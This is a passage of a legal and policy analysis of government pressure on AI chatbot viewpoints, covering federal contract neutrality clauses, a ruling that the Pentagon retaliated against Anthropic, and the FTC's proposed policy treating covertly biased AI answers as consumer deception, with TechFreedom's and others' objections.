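A person who suspects that a chatbot has become blander because of federal pressure would face both problems. Developers change their models constantly, for many reasons, and users rarely see why. FIRE, a free speech group, adds that people cannot sue federal officials for money damages over First Amendment violations. A vendor is much better placed because it has the contract clause in writing and knows what officials told it and what it changed in response. NetChoice also reads *Vullo* as indicating that pressured companies suffer their own First Amendment injury. But a vendor that depends on federal business may prefer to comply, which is the behavior Szóka complained about.

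In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act to make such suits easier. McKinney (2026) explains in *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* that the act would let people sue officials who coerce or try to coerce AI providers over lawful speech. It would also create a system for disclosing what officials say to those companies about users' expression.

### A vendor with two models

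Suppose a company sells agencies a custom model and offers the public a different one, and an agency asks that the custom model summarize benefit rules without adding opinions about DEI. This request is very likely lawful because the agency is describing the product it wants, and the company can still design its public model to express any views the company chooses.

By the same reasoning, the agency could probably require the custom model to defend the president's tariffs when it answers citizens on the agency's website, because governments may promote their own policies. Other laws might prevent that, but under *Rust* and *Summum* the First Amendment offers little basis for objecting. Anyone who defends the order by arguing that the government may choose its own message has to accept that a later president could choose a very different one.

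The agency has a weaker case if it provides the model to people who speak for themselves, such as university researchers drafting their own papers. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on what federally funded lawyers could argue for poor clients, partly because those lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government.

The agency might instead say it will buy the custom model only if the public model is also neutral. That is probably unlawful under *AOSI*, because the condition governs what the company says to people who have nothing to do with the contract. Requiring the company to sign a statement rejecting DEI would be worse, because it would closely resemble the pledge the Court struck down in that case. *Vullo* applies if an official makes either demand by phone and hints that the next contract depends on it.

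The hard case is a condition that formally covers only the government's custom model but in practice also affects the one offered to the public. Both models may well come from the same expensive training run. GSA's June draft barred vendors from embedding partisan judgments through the choice of training data, and a company that had to change its data would need to either train a second model from scratch or change its public one. In *Rust*, the Court assumed that a clinic could keep its two programs separate. It is an open question how much a vendor must spend to maintain separate models before the condition starts to look like the one in *AOSI*. The order itself poses less of a problem, since a vendor can give the federal model its own system prompt or disclose the judgments built into it.

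### The Anthropic ruling

In September 2026, a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechFreedom had taken Anthropic's side in the spring, when Barthold, Boulton and Jung argued on Tech Policy Podcast's *AI and the First Amendment* that the company should win its First Amendment suit. Szóka was not on that episode.

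Government contractors have been protected from retaliation for their speech since *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a trash hauler who lost a county contract after criticizing the commissioners. In general, a company has to show that the First Amendment protects what it said and that the government did it real harm because of that speech. The government may choose another supplier because it dislikes the product or the terms, but it may not punish a supplier for its opinions.

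A company can win a retaliation claim without any court deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech, because the company's own public statements clearly are. But a finding of retaliation doesn't settle whether an agency may require neutrality in a contract. Retaliation depends on officials' motives for harming a particular company, whereas a neutrality clause applies to every bidder, and its terms are known in advance. A vendor that lost a sale because its model failed such a clause could use the Anthropic ruling if it had evidence that officials applied the clause to punish it for something it had said. Without that evidence, it would have to challenge the clause itself, and would probably need to show that the clause applied to more than the model the agency was buying.

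## Whether biased AI answers can be policed as consumer deception

A neutrality clause in a federal contract affects only companies that sell to the government. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that could affect any company offering a chatbot to the public, relying on its power under Section 5 of the FTC Act to police deceptive practices. Szóka, Jung and Boulton filed TechFreedom's objections on July 31.

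### From executive order to proposed statement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. Most of it concerns state AI laws. Trump wrote that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. He gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

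On March 10, 2026, the day before the deadline, TechFreedom published a letter urging the FTC to take public comments first. In TechFreedom's announcement, Jung pointed out that the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, both from the same party, so dissenting views would have to come from the comments. He added that courts may give an agency's view more weight if the agency has consulted the public.

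The FTC missed the deadline but did ask for comments, which were due by July 31. The commissioners voted 2-0 for the proposal, and the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August 2026. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets the law, and a court could disagree.

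### The FTC's theory

In the FTC's view, companies that market AI promise, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems will try to give the best answers they can within the limits of technology and resources. Users believe this and rely on the answers. If a company secretly trains its model to serve some other aim, users don't get what they were promised, and the company's motive is no defense.

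Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether rent control lowers rents, and the developer has trained the model to play down the evidence on one side. The tenant can't see the training and has no reason to suspect it. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices".

The proposal has limits. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the FTC generally does not object to hallucinations, the errors a model makes because of technical limitations. The FTC also accepts that AI systems serve several aims at once, often as users expect. And a company can avoid liability by clearly telling users that its model is designed to put other aims ahead of theirs.

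Biased AI answers are a recognizable consumer protection concern. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, starts from a similar premise in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (FDD, 2026). People now take financial, legal and medical questions to AI systems, so the integrity of the answers matters to them as consumers.

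Bilal Sayyed, TechFreedom's senior competition counsel, who once ran the FTC's policy planning office, supports the FTC's goal. In a separate filing made in a personal capacity, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) writes that consumers deserve to know when a system's objectives differ materially from what they reasonably expect. But in TechFreedom's press release, Sayyed said the FTC had reached a "sound goal by unsound means".

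### The claim about Colorado

The FTC predicts that a company might sacrifice accuracy for "equity" to avoid liability under Colorado's law and then hide the change from users. It argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act and is therefore preempted.

Colorado had already repealed the law Trump named, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, says the replacement uses existing civil rights laws to judge bias in decisions such as hiring and lending. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, adds that some observers had expected the FTC to drop its policy statement after the repeal. The FTC instead targeted the revised act, as the agency's summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed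 Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and was trained on the records of a firm that hired few women. The unadjusted ranking may accurately predict whom that firm would have hired, while an adjusted ranking may better predict who would do the job well. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, expects Colorado to defend its law on this basis, as a way to stop AI from repeating old distortions. So it is not obvious which ranking is the "truthful output".

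A seller that adjusts a ranking deceives its customer only if it hides the adjustment, even if the adjusted ranking is less accurate. Sayyed and Moriarty both conclude that a company can obey both Colorado's law and Section 5 by disclosing the adjustment, which would mean the two laws don't conflict.

Two groups that share some of the FTC's worries reject its solution. The Cato Institute agrees that laws like Colorado's threaten developers' free speech, but fears the FTC would make itself the judge of truth. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) agrees that a uniform national policy may be better than a patchwork of state rules, but knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

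### Policing the advertisement or the answer

Szóka and colleagues say the FTC's power covers only commercial speech. The agency wrote in its 2023 guides on endorsements that it could not act against people who buy fake followers out of vanity, and its 2024 rule against impersonation leaves out political impersonation. Most chatbot answers, such as an explanation of the causes of the Civil War for a student, do not propose a sale and so are not commercial speech either.

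Szóka drew this line between commercial and expressive activity in a November 2025 article for Concurrences, a competition law publisher. The filing cites it in response to the FTC's admission that the line on bias "may be difficult to draw". Szóka and his colleagues think the line is clear, because the government may regulate business practices but not the balance of opinion.

They also object to the FTC's claim that motive is irrelevant, arguing that speech can't be commercial without an economic motive. The passage they quote from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) shows only that an economic motive isn't enough by itself to make speech commercial. Sayyed thinks the FTC is right about motive. The two positions are compatible because motive can help a court decide whether speech is commercial without excusing a misleading commercial claim.

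Moriarty's reading of the proposal poses a more serious problem for TechFreedom. He takes it to mean that the FTC would police companies' claims about their models rather than the models' answers. A company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked, so long as it did not expressly or implicitly promise otherwise. Advertising is commercial speech, so the FTC could have jurisdiction over the promise even if the First Amendment fully protects every answer.

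Szóka partly accepts this, saying in the press release that companies' marketing claims "might be commercial speech" while the underlying content is not. But to prove that a company broke a promise of objectivity, the FTC would have to compare the promise with the answers, and on a disputed subject it would need its own view of what an objective answer is. Szóka argues that the FTC would then be correcting the balance of private speech, which *Moody v. NetChoice* forbids.

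FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has expressed similar doubts. Moriarty recalls that when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, Ferguson dissented, saying the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so no one outside the government can tell whether his objection would also apply to the 2026 proposal.

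### Encyclopedias, Fox News and two health books

Szóka and colleagues apply their argument to encyclopedias. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised accuracy, fairness and freedom from political or religious bias "of any kind". Microsoft called its Encarta encyclopedia "trustworthy" and "accurate" in 2003. The FTC brought cases against encyclopedia publishers over how they sold the books, but Szóka and colleagues say it has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity.

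In 2004, the activist group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. FTC Chairman Timothy Muris declined because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content". Although the slogan was marketing for a profitable business, it described the journalism. In 2017, Fox switched to "Most watched. Most trusted," and the first of those claims can be checked against ratings.

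These examples show how the FTC has used its discretion, but they don't establish what a court would allow, because no judge ruled on either the encyclopedias' promises or Fox's slogan. Encyclopedias also differ from chatbots in practice, because every buyer gets the same printed text, which reviewers can examine, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user under instructions the user may never see.

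The FTC has sometimes challenged advertising for publications. Rodale Press advertised *The Health Finder* as an encyclopedia where readers would find the answer to any health problem. In 1967 the FTC found that the ads in effect promised readers they could prevent most diseases. It said it was judging the ads, not the book. In *Rodale Press v. FTC* (1968), an appeals court vacated the FTC's order because the agency had changed its theory without fair notice, which weakens the case as a precedent.

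*FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020) is more useful. Agora published a book about a method for reversing type 2 diabetes and sold no drug or treatment. As Szóka and colleagues describe the ruling, the district court refused to make the publisher prove the book's medical theories with scientific evidence, but found two actionable misrepresentations in the advertising. Agora said the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it dealt only with diet. Agora also called the method "scientifically proven" to work in 28 days without evidence of any such test.

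The diet claim shows that a regulator may sometimes look at the content of protected speech, because somebody had to open the book to learn that the ad was false. Szóka and colleagues reply that this took no subjective judgment. Their principle is therefore narrower than their statement that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy "without policing accuracy". Under that principle, the FTC may check a promise against the content when the answer is a plain fact, but not when it must first take a side in a political or historical dispute.

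On this view, the FTC could still punish plenty of AI marketing. It could act against hidden advertising, such as a chatbot recommending a mattress because the manufacturer had secretly paid for the recommendation, or against a company that advertised its chatbot's diet plan as clinically proven to cure diabetes when nobody had tested it. Sayyed gives other examples from past FTC cases, such as unsupported claims that an AI product can replace a lawyer or detect weapons.

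Some promises about bias may be enforceable too. Sayyed would let the FTC check whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources its maker named or avoided data its maker promised to avoid. If a company advertised a news chatbot as drawing on 20 listed newspapers but secretly instructed it to ignore the ten conservative ones, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions without deciding which newspapers are right. Szóka and colleagues don't discuss such a promise, but under their account of *Agora* the company would have little protection.

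### Is "truth-seeking" a promise?

The marketing lines that the FTC quotes are much vaguer. OpenAI says it is "working hard" to make AI systems more useful and reliable. Anthropic calls helpfulness one of Claude's most important traits, and xAI describes Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Szóka and colleagues consider these statements puffery, meaning boastful or vague marketing that nobody can prove true or false. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC generally won't pursue such claims.

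Their main precedent is *Prager University v. Google* (2020). PragerU, which makes conservative videos, argued that YouTube's treatment of its videos contradicted the company's professed commitment to free speech. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were opinion or puffery. The court was applying the Lanham Act, which allows private suits over false advertising, so the ruling doesn't directly limit the FTC. But Section 5 deception cases also require a claim that could mislead people.

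The puffery defense is weaker for Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Accuracy is hard to define for marriage advice or a persuasive essay, but Sayyed accepts that it is a meaningful benchmark for factual questions. ICLE points out that the major companies also warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, says accuracy "will never reach 100%". Such warnings help less against a complaint about deliberate steering than against one about mistakes, because a user who knows a chatbot can be wrong may still assume that nobody designed it to favor one side.

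The FTC therefore needs an implied promise, one that consumers infer from the product and its marketing as a whole. Moriarty argues that the agency's case law makes this difficult. In *International Harvester* (1984), which involved tractors that could spray hot fuel, FTC staff argued that selling a product implied a basic level of safety. The commissioners rejected that theory because it would have expanded the concept of deception "virtually without limits". If selling a chatbot implies that it is free of ideology, a later FTC could also find implied promises about privacy or the legality of the training data.

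### What an 8.7% figure can prove

When an implied claim is not evident from an advertisement itself, the 1983 policy calls for outside evidence of how consumers understand the ad. This evidence can come from surveys, consumer testimony or copy tests, in which researchers show people an ad and ask what message they took from it.

The FTC's evidence on user expectations is a Forbes article about Anthropic research. The article reported that 8.7% of users checked "facts and claims that matter" in their conversations with Claude. The FTC restated this as a claim that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without further checking. It concluded that consumers overwhelmingly trust the system to be designed around their own objectives.

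Szóka and colleagues reply that users may just be busy, lazy or not very invested in the answer. Sayyed grants that the figure may show reliance, but says it doesn't show what people believe about a model's training. Someone can rely on a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The figure also covers only conversations with one company's product, so it would presumably miss a person who checked an answer in a separate search.

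A survey could fill part of this gap by asking users what they think a chatbot's developer has trained it to do. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from businesses to gather such evidence, along with the claims companies actually make. But a survey might show that users' expectations conflict. Cato argues that large groups of users each want answers that fit their own views on guns, immigration or gender, so any answer will disappoint some of them.

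Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples all involve left-wing aims. The FTC exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce legally unprotected content, but a user who runs into a hidden safety restriction also doesn't get what they asked for. Cato's example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company re-released with safety filters that send some questions to less capable models. The exemption may cover part of that practice, but Sayyed sees no basis for the exemption in deception law unless evidence shows that users expect safety limits and don't expect ideological ones.

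### A pledge the government requires

A deceptive claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer buys or does. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business wouldn't pay to advertise something its customers didn't care about.

Szóka and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails when the government requires the claim. Their example is the federal procurement rule proposed on June 17, 2026, which would have required vendors to promise a neutral, nonpartisan model. If a company makes that promise to qualify for a contract, it is responding to what the government wants, so the promise is weak evidence of what consumers care about. Otherwise one agency could demand a pledge of neutrality and another could punish the company for breaking it.

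The argument defeats the presumption, but the pledge may still be usable as evidence in some cases. The FTC could try to show by other means that consumers saw the pledge and chose the product because of it. A company that repeated the pledge in its television ads would be making a voluntary marketing claim.

### Would a warning label solve the problem?

The FTC says a company can avoid a deception charge by disclosing that its model puts certain objectives ahead of what users request or expect. The disclosure must be prominent enough to dispel the idea that the system is designed to give "the best answer possible", so fine print in the terms of service would not be enough.

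Szóka and colleagues call this compelled speech. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) that officials can't force people to profess a belief. The Court does allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about commercial products, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it refused to extend that rule to notices about abortion. Political bias in AI is also controversial. A developer who trains a model to mention historical discrimination may believe this produces better answers, and the FTC's disclosure would require the developer to say the opposite.

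Sayyed suggests that the FTC could avoid this problem by accepting a company's own accurate description of its model's objectives, such as "we train the model to avoid stereotypes about race and sex". The constitutional problem arises if the company must instead adopt the FTC's description of that choice as ideology that overrides the user's wishes. Sayyed thinks the draft gives no assurance that a neutral description would be enough.

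Advertisers often have to add a qualification to a misleading claim, and most such requirements are lawful. The compelled speech argument therefore depends partly on whether the company has made a misleading claim. If it has promised that its model contains no political instructions, requiring it to disclose any that exist is an ordinary correction, but if it has only called the model "helpful", the requirement looks more like a penalty for the model's opinions. Trump's December order addresses a similar danger in state laws by directing the Commerce Department to identify those that may compel AI companies to make unconstitutional disclosures.

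### Comparing chatbots and the Fairness Doctrine

Szóka and colleagues would rely on competition to address bias. Users can ask several chatbots the same question, compare the answers and switch. ICLE cites Google's quick response to the outcry over Gemini's pictures as evidence that this works. The 1983 policy partly supports the argument, because it says the FTC should look closely before bringing cases about inexpensive, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate.

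Comparison works best when the bias is visible, as it was in those pictures. A user who asks three chatbots about rent control may not notice evidence that all three leave out. Even if the answers differ, the user can't tell whether one developer gave its model a political instruction or the models learned from different data. Sayyed acknowledges that alternatives are not enough when a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. Competition is therefore a better remedy for openly opinionated chatbots than for the hidden steering the FTC describes.

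The filing ends with the Fairness Doctrine, an FCC policy that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Szóka and colleagues write that Congress tried to restore the doctrine after the FCC repealed it, and that President Reagan vetoed the bill. But their own footnotes show that Reagan vetoed the bill in June 1987, before the FCC repealed the doctrine in August. The mistake doesn't affect their point that a conservative president thought regulation was the wrong way to address a biased press.

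The Fairness Doctrine is less helpful to them as a legal precedent. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce, a reason that doesn't apply to chatbots. The doctrine also required broadcasters to air views they might have preferred to leave out. The FTC's proposal would let a company keep a one-sided model if it disclosed the slant, though a company unsure what disclosure the FTC would accept might find it safer to change the answers.
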